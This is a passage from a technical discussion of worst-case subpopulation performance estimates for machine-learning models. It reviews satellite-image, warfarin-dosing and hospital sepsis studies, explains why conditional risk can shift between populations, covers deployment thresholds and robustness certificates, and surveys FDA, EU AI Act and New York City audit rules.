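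Naming a group in advance also makes a problem easier to prove. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 10% and a group has 400 people in the test set. If it is the only group tested, an observed error rate of 12.5% is enough to show that the model exceeds the limit. If it is one of 34,716 groups searched on the same data, the observed rate has to be about 17%.

W_α is more useful when nobody can write a convincing list of groups, as with combinations of age and genetic markers in warfarin dosing, or when the mix of people is likely to change in a way that no named group captures. If the regression is sound, a low W_α also means that average loss is low for any large enough group that Z can define, including one that a law or a later complaint might name. W_α also gives a single figure for comparing two models, without a dispute about which groups to include.

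The two can also work in sequence. Anyone testing the deterioration model would probably have checked patients with sepsis anyway, but few would have thought to check patients with both anaemia and lung disease, the group with the lowest AUROC. Now that AFISP has found this group, the next hospital to test a similar model can name it in advance and check it with a single test on its own records.

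## Whether the estimates predict performance on new data

Testers calculate a worst-case estimate from one test set, but they often want to use it to anticipate performance on other data, such as next year's cases or another hospital's patients. The estimate might predict how far a model's performance will fall on that data, or it might only show which of several models will perform best. Li and colleagues ranked models on satellite images and then checked the ranking on images from later years. Subbaswamy and colleagues estimated how much a model's accuracy would fall and compared the estimate with the model's accuracy at a second hospital. The models in both tests date from around 2021 or earlier, so the results are better evidence about the measure than about current models.

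### Satellite images from later years

Li and colleagues used FMoW-WILDS, a set of satellite images in which a model has to recognise 62 types of building and land use. It is part of the *WILDS* benchmark (2020), which uses it to test whether models can handle images from later years and also do well in every region, even though there is much less data from Africa and Oceania than from elsewhere.

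Three of the four models in the main comparison started from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two were DenseNet models. The ERM model was trained to minimise average loss, and the IRM model was trained with an added penalty meant to favour patterns that hold across domains. The third was a DPN-68 network. The fourth model, CLIP WiSE-FT, averages the weights of the original CLIP (60%) with those of a copy trained further on satellite images (40%). Li and colleagues chose that mixture because its accuracy matched that of the other models.

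They estimated worst-case loss on 11,483 images from 2013 or earlier that the models had not trained on. Z contained each image's location, region, year and cloud cover, with or without the correct land-use type. They then measured performance on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018:

| Model | Accuracy, to 2013 | Loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, Africa 2016–2018 | Loss, Africa 2016–2018 |
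|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss on the older images but was the least accurate of the four models on the later ones. CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest estimated worst-case loss, by a margin that grew as the subpopulation size shrank, and it was the most accurate on later images, both overall and in Africa. With over 22,000 images, each overall accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a lead of three to five points is unlikely to be due to chance.

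Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with two weaker ImageNet networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11. They matched each one with a different mixture of the two CLIP models that had about the same accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy, to 2013 | Loss, to 2013 | W_0.10 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Loss, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-24 | 47% | 2.84 | 3.47 | 45% | 2.85 |
| ResNet-18 | 48% | 2.84 | 5.05 | 40% | 3.36 |
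| CLIP WiSE-27 | 51% | 3.07 | 3.54 | 48% | 3.08 |
| VGG-11 | 51% | 3.06 | 6.07 | 45% | 3.68 |

In both pairs, the two models had nearly equal accuracy and average loss on the older images, but the CLIP mixture had a much better worst-case estimate and did better on the later images.

### What the satellite result is worth

This result is weaker support for the measure than it looks, because a tester using the original average loss would also have picked CLIP WiSE-FT. That average was only 1.6 before Li and colleagues reset the model's temperature so that its average loss matched its weakest rival's.

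The rescaling itself probably explains much of the worst-case result. A change of temperature can raise a model's average loss by making it either too confident or too hesitant. Here it must have made CLIP WiSE-FT too hesitant, because its three losses in the table closely fit a simple formula:

loss ≈ 2.25 + 1.35 × error rate

On this reading, CLIP WiSE-FT has a loss of about 2.25 on images it classifies correctly and about 3.6 on images it gets wrong. A loss of 2.25 means the model typically gave the right land-use type a probability of only about 10%, even when it ranked that type first. Even a group of images that it always got wrong would have an average loss of only about 3.6. DenseNet ERM has the same average loss and accuracy overall, but if its loss on correctly classified images is close to zero, its loss on each misclassified image is about 7. So even if the two models misclassified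 exactly the same images, CLIP WiSE-FT would have a much lower worst-case loss.

Changing the temperature doesn't affect accuracy, so it can't explain CLIP WiSE-FT's higher accuracy on later images. But the worst-case estimate could have favoured that model because of temperature alone, rather than any difference in which images the models get wrong. Comparing worst-case error rates would have avoided this problem.

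ResNet-18 and VGG-11 are networks of the same general kind and can be compared without the CLIP rescaling. ResNet-18 had the lower worst-case loss (5.05 against 6.07) and the lower loss on later images (3.36 against 3.68). Its average loss on the older images was also lower, so average loss would have led to the same choice. Neither the worst-case loss nor the average loss predicted which network would be more accurate on later images, where VGG-11 was right 45% of the time and ResNet-18 40%, as their accuracies on the older images would have suggested.

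The experiment also provides less independent evidence than one might expect from eight models. Every successful prediction was that a CLIP mixture would beat a network pretrained on ImageNet, so always choosing CLIP would have worked just as well. Li and colleagues included CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, because earlier work had found it robust, including on these satellite images.

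Li and colleagues also leave unclear which estimator produced the figures. They write that they used their debiased procedure, but their appendix describes the calculation in the notation they use for plug-in estimates. The steps it gives are to fit boosted trees on half of the older images, estimate on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results. Debiasing would probably not reverse the ranking, since the fitted risks seem to understate extreme losses more for the ImageNet networks than for CLIP.

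The definition of W_α gives no guarantee for the later images, because Z included the year and no subpopulation of images from 2013 or earlier can contain images from 2016. If the estimate does predict performance in later years, it is because models that do badly on some of the older images also tend to do badly on new ones. That tendency is plausible but has to be shown by experiment.

### Warfarin doses without a second population

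Li and colleagues' other study on real data compared models that predict a patient's correct dose of warfarin. The correct dose can differ tenfold between patients, and doctors had found it by trial and error for the 4,788 patients in the data. An earlier study had found that a linear model predicted doses better on average than several more complicated methods, including neural networks. Li and colleagues compared linear regression with ridge regression (a version that shrinks the coefficients), random forests and boosted trees to see whether a linear model also predicted well in the worst subpopulations.

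Linear regression closely matched the other three models at every subpopulation size tested, down to 5%. It is also the simplest of the four and the easiest to interpret, which is a reason to prefer it. But all four models did much worse on small subpopulations, and in the worst 5% of patients the loss was as much as six times the average. At six times the average, that 5% would account for 30% of the total squared error.

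Li and colleagues didn't test the models on a second population, so their study can't show whether the estimates predict performance on new patients. The sixfold figure also needs checking as a description of the original patients. If a model's errors followed the same normal distribution for every patient, no group would be worse served than any other, and the true worst-case loss would equal the average. Yet the largest 5% of individual squared errors would average about 5.6 times the overall mean.

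If the regression badly overfitted, its fitted risks would vary almost as much as the individual losses. The plug-in estimate could then be close to 5.6 times the average even if the true ratio were 1. The debiased estimate would remove the excess, but Li and colleagues don't say in their account of the warfarin study which estimator they used, and their 2021 paper included only the plug-in estimator.

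The similar results for the four models don't show whether the gap is real, because a group of patients whose doses are hard to predict and the same amount of overfitting would each raise the worst-case loss of all four. A direct check would be to calculate the average observed loss for the held-out patients with the highest 5% of fitted risks. If it is also about six times the overall average, the gap is real.

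### Sepsis at a second hospital

Subbaswamy and colleagues came closer to directly testing whether the estimated level is right. Their model diagnosed sepsis in emergency patients from 17 measurements, including vital signs, laboratory results and demographics. They built it from four years of records at one hospital, Hospital A, and estimated its worst-case accuracy on 10,000 patients held out from those records. Hospital B, in the same health network, had a similar mix of patients and rate of sepsis, but its doctors ordered a particular laboratory test for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at Hospital A.

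They made the prediction in three steps, using only Hospital A's patients and Hospital B's testing rate:

1. They held demographics and disease status fixed, so that only the ordering of the test could change.
2. For each subpopulation size, they found the worst subset of patients, its estimated accuracy and the share of its patients who had the test.
3. They looked for the size at which that share reached 23%, which turned out to be 0.39.

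If nothing else differed between the hospitals, the model's accuracy at Hospital B should be no lower than the worst-case accuracy for subpopulations of that size. The actual accuracy was lower than Hospital A's average and roughly equal to the worst-case estimate, well within its 95% confidence interval.

The close match is a little surprising, because a worst case is only a limit and there was no reason to expect Hospital B to reach it. They probably matched because there was little room for the worst case to be lower. The worst subset contained 39% of Hospital A's patients, and 23% of those had the test, so its tested patients made up 9% of everyone at the hospital. Only 11% of everyone had been tested, so the subset already included about four-fifths of them. When only one yes-or-no attribute can change, the overall testing rate mostly determines the accuracy, unless testing affects the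 model's errors much more for some patients than for others. If twenty attributes could change, the worst case could be far below the accuracy at any real hospital.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also had the advantage of knowing what differed between the hospitals and by how much. A tester could often find out another hospital's testing rate, since this requires no diagnoses, but would rarely know that it was the only important difference. And because sepsis is so rare, missed cases hardly affect accuracy, so predicted and actual accuracy could match well even if the model seriously failed to detect the disease.

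They also estimated worst-case accuracy for a second model they had trained to be less sensitive to changes in test ordering. It did better than the standard model as the subpopulation size shrank, significantly so at sizes of 0.1 or less. But the comparison with Hospital B covered only the standard model, so it doesn't show whether the estimates would have ranked the two models correctly there.

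Within the standard model's worst subsets, sepsis and test orders became less strongly correlated as the subsets got smaller. So the model did worst where doctors tested widely instead of concentrating on patients likely to have sepsis. Even without data from a second hospital, a hospital could check for this testing pattern before it uses the model.

### When the same kind of person gets a different result

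The main objection to using W_α as a forecast is that it covers changes in who appears, while assuming that the model's expected loss for people with the same attributes stays the same. Write μ₀(Z) for the conditional risk in the old population, μ₁(Z) for the conditional risk in the new one, and Q for the new mix of people. Then

new average loss = E_Q[μ₀(Z)] + E_Q[μ₁(Z) − μ₀(Z)]

where E_Q is the average over the new mix. W_α limits the part that uses the old risks, as long as no type of person has become more than 1/α times as common. It doesn't limit the other part, the average change in risk for people with the same attributes, and the old test set contains no information about that change.

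In the invented population used earlier, where the error rate peaks at the median age, the average error rate is 13.3% and W_0.2 is 25.3%. If the error rate at a new clinic were 10 points higher at every age, the average would be 23.3% even with the same mix of ages, and 35.3% with the worst mix that W_0.2 allows.

The conditional risk can change even if the relationship between the model's inputs and the right answer does not. If Z is age alone, the risk for 60-year-olds may be higher at the new clinic than at the old one because they have more illnesses there and the model does worse on patients with those illnesses. If Z also includes illnesses, this difference becomes a change in the mix of people, which W_α can cover. The choice of Z therefore affects both how believable the assumption is and how high the estimate is.

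An experiment with US census data shows how a missing attribute causes this problem. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on data from West Virginia to predict who was employed, without using education as an input. They applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Education affects employment, so people with the same inputs to the model had different chances of having a job in the two states. The model's accuracy in Maryland was 61%, and it rose to 70% when the researchers added education to the West Virginia data and refitted the model.

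They also show how a tester with labelled records from both populations can separate the two causes of a fall in performance. The tester trains a classifier to estimate, from a record's attributes, the probability π that it comes from the new population. If there are equally many old and new records, each old record gets a weight of π and each new one a weight of 1 − π. The weighted sets then have the same mix of attributes, concentrated on cases that are common in both populations. Any difference in their average loss comes from changed outcomes, and the rest of the fall comes from the change in mix.

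The tester can only do this after collecting labelled records from the new population, so it explains a fall in performance instead of predicting one. But it shows how often the assumption behind W_α fails.

### How often outcomes change

The evidence from tabular data about people is unfavourable. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied natural shifts between tabular data sets. The original version covered 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, and attributed the fall mainly to changed outcomes in 80% of them. In a later revision, with 172 pairs from eight data sets, changed outcomes were again the most common kind of shift. Hongseok Namkoong, who helped develop W_α, co-wrote both this paper and the census study.

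The 80% applies only to pairs with a large fall in accuracy, so it doesn't mean that outcomes change substantially in 80% of all moves to a new population. But the moves with a large fall are the ones a tester most wants to be warned about.

The pairs in such studies also overlap. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses 7,650 shifts between places, based on three US census tasks. That is three times the number of ordered pairs among 51 places (3 × 51 × 50), so each place appears in many pairs, and one unusual place can affect many results. The paper says changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes are common in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders. It contrasts this with image recognition, where people label the same kind of picture the same way wherever it comes from.

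If that contrast is right, satellite images are a relatively easy case for W_α, and medical records are a hard one. Cai and colleagues found some support for this when they used their method to compare images in the satellite data from before 2013 with those from 2016 onwards. For a standard network, most of the fall in accuracy came from a change in the mix of image features, as the network represented them, rather than from a change in outcomes for images with the same features.

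They found the opposite for a network trained to produce similar features for old and new images. Most of its drop in accuracy came from changed outcomes, and it was no more accurate on the new images than the standard network. The images were the same for both networks, so whether outcomes "changed" depends on which features the tester holds fixed. A finding about a network's internal features doesn't show that the conditional risk is stable for images with the same location, year and cloud cover.

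Real shifts often involve both causes. Singh and colleagues trained a model on census data from Nebraska to predict who had public health insurance, then used it in Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7% lower. They found that the change in the mix of people and the change in outcomes had each harmed at least one sizeable group. Accuracy fell by 19.4% in the group identified by their test for changed outcomes, which made up about half of the people in the Louisiana data. Someone using a worst-case estimate from Nebraska might have anticipated harm from a different mix of people, but not from changed outcomes.

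In a comparison of 45 methods with 90,000 configurations, Wang and colleagues also found that training methods designed to withstand distribution shift did no better than ordinary ones. Some of the shift-resistant methods minimise a worst-case loss over many possible populations. Basic choices, such as the type of model and its settings, mattered more than which populations the method guarded against. This is only indirect evidence about testing, because a measure can be a poor target for training and still be a useful warning. But it suggests that performance on the worst mix of old cases often does not determine performance in a new setting.

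### Average accuracy as a rival predictor

A worst-case estimate takes more work and more data than an average, so it should predict something that the average does not. For images, average accuracy is often already a good predictor of performance on new data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models on old and new data and found that models that were more accurate on the old data tended to be more accurate on the new. The correlation was strong on several image collections, including FMoW-WILDS, and held across different types of network, amounts of training data and training times. It was weaker for some artificial distortions of images and for a set of tissue slides.

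The same pattern appears in Li and colleagues' study among the five networks that started from ImageNet. Four of them lost 8 percentage points of accuracy on the later images, and VGG-11 lost 6. Subtracting 8 points from each one's accuracy on the older images would therefore have predicted its accuracy on the later images to within about two points, without any worst-case estimate. The three CLIP mixtures lost only 2 to 5 points.

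*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) builds on this correlation with a method that needs no labels for the new data. It measures how often pairs of models give the same answer on the old data and on the new. When models' accuracy on the new data is linearly related to their accuracy on the old, their agreement follows nearly the same line, so a tester can use the agreement line to estimate accuracy on the new data. The method requires unlabelled cases from the new population, which a tester may not have before a model goes into use, whereas W_α needs only the old test set.

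Average accuracy predicts performance on new data much less reliably when outcomes change. In Wang and colleagues' tabular data, accuracy in the old population explained 75% to 84% of the variation between models in the new one when mainly the mix of people changed, but only 4% to 51% when mainly outcomes changed. W_α assumes that outcomes stay the same, so there is no particular reason to expect it to predict better in those cases.

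*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the correlation can even reverse: with noisy data and irrelevant features, models that are more accurate on old data can be less accurate on new data. The same can happen when a model relies on shortcuts, features that go with the right answer in the old data but not in general. W_α could reveal a shortcut if the shortcut already fails for some cases in the old test set and Z separates those cases from the rest. For example, a hospital model that relies on a mark found only on one scanner's images might do badly on the few test images from other scanners. If every test image came from that scanner, neither the worst-case estimate nor the average would reveal the problem.

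To test fairly whether W_α improves on a prediction from the average, researchers could take many models of several kinds, predict each one's error rate on new data from its average error rate on old data, and check whether models with a high worst-case error rate do worse than predicted. In Li and colleagues' study, only the CLIP mixtures clearly depart from the other models' pattern, and the higher temperature would have given CLIP WiSE-FT a low worst-case loss in any case.

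## Deciding whether a model is fit to deploy

A tester can use a worst-case estimate to decide whether to deploy a model, approving it if its worst-case loss over all subpopulations above a chosen size is acceptable. The tester has to choose the attributes Z, the loss, the minimum subpopulation size α and the highest acceptable loss. The tester should write down all four choices before seeing any results, because many models will pass under one combination and fail under another.

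Take the invented population in which the error rate rises from 5% for the youngest and oldest people to 30% at the median age, and suppose that the highest acceptable error rate is 25%. The worst-case error rate is 24.3% for a quarter of the population, 25.3% for a fifth and 27.6% for a tenth. A developer who sees these figures before choosing the subpopulation size α can pick 0.25 because the model passes at that size, and the reported figures would still be correct. If the average loss is acceptable, the model always passes at some size, since the worst case at α = 1 is the average.

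The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same principle to medical devices in its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It wants manufacturers to set their success criteria and statistical plan in advance, hide the test data from the model's developers, and justify the sample size.

The right sample size depends on how far below the limit the model's worst case is expected to be. Suppose α is 0.1 and the limit is 25%. A model with a true worst case of 20% needs about 4,000 test records for an 80% chance of passing at the usual 95% confidence. If its true worst case is 23%, it needs about 27,000.

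### Comparing a confidence limit with the threshold

When the estimate is 24%, the true figure could easily be 27%, which is above the 25% limit. The tester should therefore compare the limit with the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. The FDA generally does not accept a main analysis based on the estimate alone, because such an analysis ignores statistical uncertainty. The agency usually uses two-sided 95% intervals, which are slightly stricter because they use 1.96 standard errors.

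If the upper limit is below the threshold, the model passes. If the lower limit is above the threshold, the model fails, and otherwise the data can't settle the question. The table gives typical lower and upper limits for the age example, assuming that the regression ranks people correctly and that each estimate equals the true value:

| Subpopulation size (α) | Worst-case error rate | Limits with 5,000 records | Limits with 20,000 records |
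|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.6% | 18.3–20.9%, pass | 18.9–20.2%, pass |
| 33.3% | 22.6% | 20.9–24.3%, pass | 21.8–23.4%, pass |
| 25% | 24.3% | 22.3–26.3%, undecided | 23.3–25.3%, undecided |
| 20% | 25.3% | 23.1–27.6%, undecided | 24.2–26.5%, undecided |
| 10% | 27.6% | 24.3–30.9%, undecided | 25.9–29.2%, fail |

If the tester had set α to 0.1, 5,000 records would be too few to prove the model unacceptable, but they would give no good reason to deploy it either. With 20,000 records, the model clearly fails.

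### The robustness certificate

When people can't agree on a subpopulation size, they may still agree on an acceptable loss. The tester can then look for the smallest size at which the worst case is acceptable, which Li and colleagues call a certificate of robustness, α*:

α* = smallest α for which W_α ≤ acceptable loss

In the age example, solving 0.30 − 0.25α + α²/12 = 0.25 gives α* ≈ 0.215, so the model is acceptable for every subpopulation that makes up more than about a fifth of the population. A smaller α* is better, and a value near 1 means the model fails even some groups that include most of the population. Someone still has to decide how small α* must be, preferably before the tester calculates it.

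Because W_α never rises as α grows, the tester can find α* by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains it. At α = 0.5 the worst case is 19.6%, which is acceptable, so α* is at most 0.5. The worst case is also acceptable at 0.25, but at 0.125 it is 27.0%, which is too high, so α* lies between 0.125 and 0.25. Ten halvings locate α* to within 0.001.

Li and colleagues run this search on the plug-in estimates, not the debiased ones, because the plug-in curve never rises with α and so crosses the threshold only once, whereas the debiased estimates can cross it several times. But errors in the fitted risks then carry over to the certificate. A noisy fit makes the model look worse than it is, as an earlier example showed, and a fit that is too smooth makes it look better. Suppose the regression in the age example halves everyone's distance from the average. The highest fitted risk is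 then 21.7% instead of 30%, so the plug-in curve never reaches 25%. The estimated certificate is therefore zero, and the model appears acceptable for every group, however small. The debiased estimates would still be right on average, as shown earlier.

A safer method uses the debiased estimates and their upper confidence limits at a list of sizes fixed in advance. The tester starts with the largest size, works down, and stops at the first one whose upper limit exceeds the threshold. The certificate is the last size that passed. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because to certify too small a size, the tester would first have to pass the largest size on the list that should fail, which has at most a 5% chance of happening if the confidence limits are valid. In the age example, with a fine enough list, this typically gives a certificate of about 0.30 with 5,000 records and 0.26 with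 20,000.

### How far off the certificate can be

Li and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the plug-in certificate, α̂. It assumes that at any fixed α the plug-in estimate is within U/α of the true worst case with some high probability. The tester picks a floor, a size below which the exact value of α* doesn't matter. With the same probability, either α* is below the floor or

|α*/α̂ − 1| ≤ U/mean[(μ̂(Z) − *q̂*)₊]

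Here *q̂* is the cut-off in the fitted risks μ̂(Z) for the floor or for α̂, whichever is smaller. The denominator is the amount by which fitted risks exceed that cut-off, averaged over all records in the fold.

Suppose that estimates at α = 0.2 are accurate to within 2 percentage points, so U is 0.004. In the age example, with the floor set at α̂ = 0.215, the denominator is about 0.0099 and the bound is 0.40, so the true α* is at most 1.4 × 0.215, or 0.30. If the acceptable error rate is instead 28.8%, α̂ is about 0.05, the denominator falls to about 0.0006, and the bound rises to about 7. The true α* could then be nearly 0.4, which means that a certificate that seems to cover groups as small as 5% of the population might cover only groups of about 40% or more.

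The bound loosens for two reasons. A small subpopulation contains few records, so its estimated loss is less accurate. Also, when α̂ is small, even an error that is large relative to α̂ is only a small shift along the curve. Li and colleagues conjecture that this difficulty is fundamental. The bound is also hard to use because a tester has to know U. The kind of finite-sample guarantee discussed earlier would put U at about 0.14 for a ten-parameter regression and 10,000 records, and with that U the bound excludes no value of α* in this example.

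A small change in the acceptable error rate can also change the certificate abruptly. If a model is wrong 10% of the time for everyone, α* is zero when the acceptable error rate is 11%, but at 9% the model fails at every subpopulation size. A tester should therefore report W_α at the chosen size alongside α*, so that readers can see how close the model is to the threshold.

### What to check before trusting a pass

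A poor regression can only lower the debiased estimate on average, so a failing result is stronger evidence than a passing one. In the age example, with a straight-line fit and 5,000 records, the upper limit for the worst tenth would typically be about 16% or less, so a model that should fail would pass easily.

Comparing several kinds of regression and plotting observed losses against fitted risks will catch many such mistakes. The tester can also plant a failure, for example by taking a group that makes up a tenth of the records, changing some of its losses from 0 to 1 until its error rate is 35%, and rerunning the procedure. If the model still passes, the procedure can't detect a failure of that kind, and the original pass means little. This check is worth repeating with groups of different shapes, such as one band of ages, two separate bands, or a band of ages within one sex.

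Named groups of particular concern need their own check, because their error rates don't depend on the regression. Using W_α in a new place assumes that people with the same attributes won't get worse results there than before. A small labelled sample from that place can test this assumption.

Monitoring should continue after deployment. The FDA's draft suggests watching for changes in patient demographics, disease prevalence and input data. The tester can also use the fitted risks to monitor new cases without knowing their correct answers, by recording the cut-off for the worst tenth and tracking the share of new cases that exceed it. If that share rises from 10% to 30% in the age example, the average error rate will rise from 13.3% to about 16.5%, provided the risk at each age and the mix of ages on each side of the cut-off stay the same.

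### A pass that needs no regression

A model can pass more quickly when losses are never negative, because the average loss in any fraction α of the population is then at most the overall average loss divided by α. A model with an average error rate of 1%, for example, can't have an error rate above 10% in any tenth of the population. If the acceptable rate for a tenth is 25%, a model passes as soon as the tester can show that its average error rate is below 2.5%. Fifteen errors in 1,000 records would be few enough, since they give an upper limit of about 2.3% for the average and so 23% for any tenth.

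This pass is worth trying first because it covers groups defined by unrecorded attributes and a badly fitted regression can't invalidate it. It doesn't help in the age example, because an average error rate of 13.3% is compatible with a 100% error rate in a tenth of the population.

This test is useful only if the loss measures the errors that matter. The model mentioned earlier that never diagnoses sepsis would pass because its average error rate is only 2.1%. A hospital should also apply the calculation to patients with sepsis alone. If the model misses 2% of them, it can't miss more than 20% of any subgroup that makes up a tenth of them.

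### Where the acceptable loss comes from

Sometimes people already know how much error they can tolerate. A clinic might decide that a dosing model can miss the right dose by more than 20% for at most one patient in four. This works best when the tester scores each prediction in terms the clinic understands, because few doctors could say whether a cross-entropy of 0.9 is acceptable.

A tester can also base the threshold on an existing model's performance. In the AFISP case study, Subbaswamy and colleagues trained a simpler model to stand in for the existing one. They used the simpler model's AUROC over all patients, 0.944, as the minimum AUROC for the main model on its worst-case subsets.

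That comparison puts the new model at a disadvantage because it sets the new model's performance on difficult patients against the old model's performance on everyone. The old model might do even worse on those patients. Falling below 0.944 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that switching models would harm anyone.

Comparing both on the same people avoids this problem. In their sepsis study, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared their model with qSOFA, a simple score that hospitals commonly use to detect deterioration. For each subpopulation size, they found the patients on whom the model did worst and measured qSOFA's accuracy on those same patients. The model was significantly more accurate at every size, so they concluded that it was safe relative to standard care under a variety of test-ordering patterns.

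The conclusion is too strong for a comparison based on accuracy. Disease status was one of the attributes held fixed, so about 2.1% of patients in every subset had sepsis. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be wrong only about 2.1% of the time, so it would beat any score with a higher error rate, including one that caught most cases but raised some false alarms. Comparing missed cases and false alarms separately would give a better answer.

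Looking only where the new model does worst can also miss the people who would lose most from the change. In this invented case, the new model is better on average:

| Group | Share of patients | New model's error rate | Current practice's error rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 30% | −10 points |
| B | 10% | 12% | 5% | +7 points |
| Everyone else | 80% | 4% | 8% | −4 points |

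The new model's worst tenth is group A, where it beats current practice, so the tester would approve it without noticing that group B is worse off than under current practice. The tester can find B by subtracting each patient's loss under current practice from their loss under the new model, then estimating the worst case of that difference. The natural threshold is zero, and the worst tenth is 7 points above it. The estimation procedure stays the same, but the quick pass no longer works because differences can be negative.

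The FDA's draft also recommends testing a diagnostic device and its comparator on the same patients. The comparator can be a clinician, an adequately validated device with the same use, or standard care.

### Deploying, restricting, collecting data or rejecting

If the model passes and the further checks find nothing wrong, the tester can recommend deploying it. If the result is undecided, the tester needs more test records.

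A model that fails may still be useful for most people. In the age example, the error rate exceeds 25% only for the 10.6% of people closest to the median age. If a clinician handles those cases, no remaining group has an error rate above 25%. A hospital that cares only about groups containing at least a tenth of patients could send just the 6% closest to the median age to a clinician, which would lower the error rate for the worst tenth of the remaining patients to about 25%. In practice, it would have to exclude somewhat more because the fitted risks are uncertain, and then confirm the result on new records.

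A restriction like this works only if the hospital knows the relevant attributes before it uses the model. A tester who included the diagnosis in Z might find that the model fails on patients with sepsis, but the hospital can't exclude those patients in advance. Excluded patients also lose any benefit the model offers, so the hospital needs to offer them an alternative that is at least as good. The FDA notes that poor performance in a subgroup can make a device unsafe for that group and affect the scope of its intended use.

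When a model performs poorly because of how a hospital works rather than who its patients are, the developer can attach a warning. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest basing this "warning label" on the worst subpopulation. The label for their sepsis model would state that performance falls where doctors order the laboratory test widely instead of selectively.

Developers can also try to fix the model. The AFISP paper recommends testing whether a gap can be corrected, for example by retraining with more records from the affected group, as it does for patients with anaemia and lung disease. The revised model then needs a fresh test set, because the old one helped identify the problem. Rejecting the model makes sense if retraining doesn't help and nobody can identify the affected people early enough to protect them, or if excluding them would leave too few people for the model to serve.

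### What a worst-case rule values

Li and colleagues base their measure on Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only when they benefit the worst-off. They apply it by treating a model's losses as something to distribute among people. Rawls proposed the principle for the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to a single piece of software extends it considerably.

A fixed threshold also departs from the difference principle, under which one chooses the available option that is best for the worst-off. Suppose that current practice is wrong 30% of the time for everyone. The model in the age example is wrong 27.6% of the time for its worst tenth and 13.3% on average, so rejecting it because 27.6% exceeds 25% leaves even the worst tenth worse off. If developers delay deployment for a year to improve the model, there will be about 167 additional errors for every 1,000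 people who need a prediction in that year. Deploying the model in the meantime would be the better choice under the difference principle.

In other cases, following the difference principle itself leads to many more errors overall. Suppose that a second model is wrong 20% of the time for everyone. Its worst tenth has a lower error rate than the first model's, so it is preferable under the difference principle, and it also meets the 25% threshold. But it makes 200 errors per 1,000 people instead of 133. It prevents about 11 errors among the 22.5% of people closest to the median age and adds about 77 among everyone else, which is seven extra errors for each one prevented.

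Whether this is worth it depends on how much an error harms someone and how badly off they already are. One way to weigh both concerns is to use a weighted average like the one described earlier, with weight λ on the worst tenth and 1 − λ on the whole population. The first model then scores 13.3 + 14.25λ and the second scores 20, so the second is better only if λ is above about 0.47. At that value, an error in the first model's worst tenth counts almost ten times as much as an error for anyone else. People can then debate whether that ratio is too high.

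A sensible compromise is to require that no large group does worse than under current practice, and then to choose among the models that pass by a weighted average. This avoids rejecting a large improvement because it misses an arbitrary target. But current practice may already treat some groups unfairly, and matching it would be too low a standard for them.

It also matters who chooses λ and the threshold. A company that chooses them alone can give little weight to people who have no say in the decision, however carefully it estimates W_α. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly consider the difference in power between the people who deploy a system and the people they use it on.

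### What regulators ask for

In its draft guidance, the FDA asks for a plan to analyse performance in subgroups, because good results in some can mask poor results in others. The plan should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, the site where the data came from and the equipment used. It should also cover conditions of use where they matter, such as the user's skill. The list doesn't include combinations of attributes. A manufacturer that claims a particular level of performance for a subgroup needs enough patients to support the claim statistically. For other subgroups, it needs only reasonable numbers.

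The FDA draft does recommend one kind of worst-case calculation, for devices that discard images they classify as low quality. The discarded images may simply be the hard ones, so the draft suggests checking what would happen if the model were wrong about all of them. If a device discards 100 of 1,000 images and makes 45 errors on the rest, its error rate is 5% on the images it kept but could be as high as 14.5% on the full set. A tester estimating W_α should do the same check, because discarded cases can't appear in any subpopulation.

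The guidance is not binding, and in early October 2026 it was still a draft. It had been on the FDA's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it had become one of the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to give the system's overall expected accuracy and its accuracy for the specific people or groups it is meant for. The instructions for use must also describe performance for these groups where appropriate. The Act largely lets the provider choose the groups and doesn't set a minimum group size.

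New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. As the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes it, employers must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates that they use the software. The city's rules require auditors to compare how often the software selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. Auditors divide each category's selection rate by the highest rate among the categories. They may exclude any category with less than 2% of the data from this comparison, but the employer must still publish that category's size and selection rate.

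That exemption avoids unreliable ratios, but if ten categories each contained 1.5% of the applicants, the audit could omit the ratios for all ten, which would together make up 15% of applicants. The audit also measures selection rather than error and doesn't cover age, and employers don't have to reach a particular score. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025.

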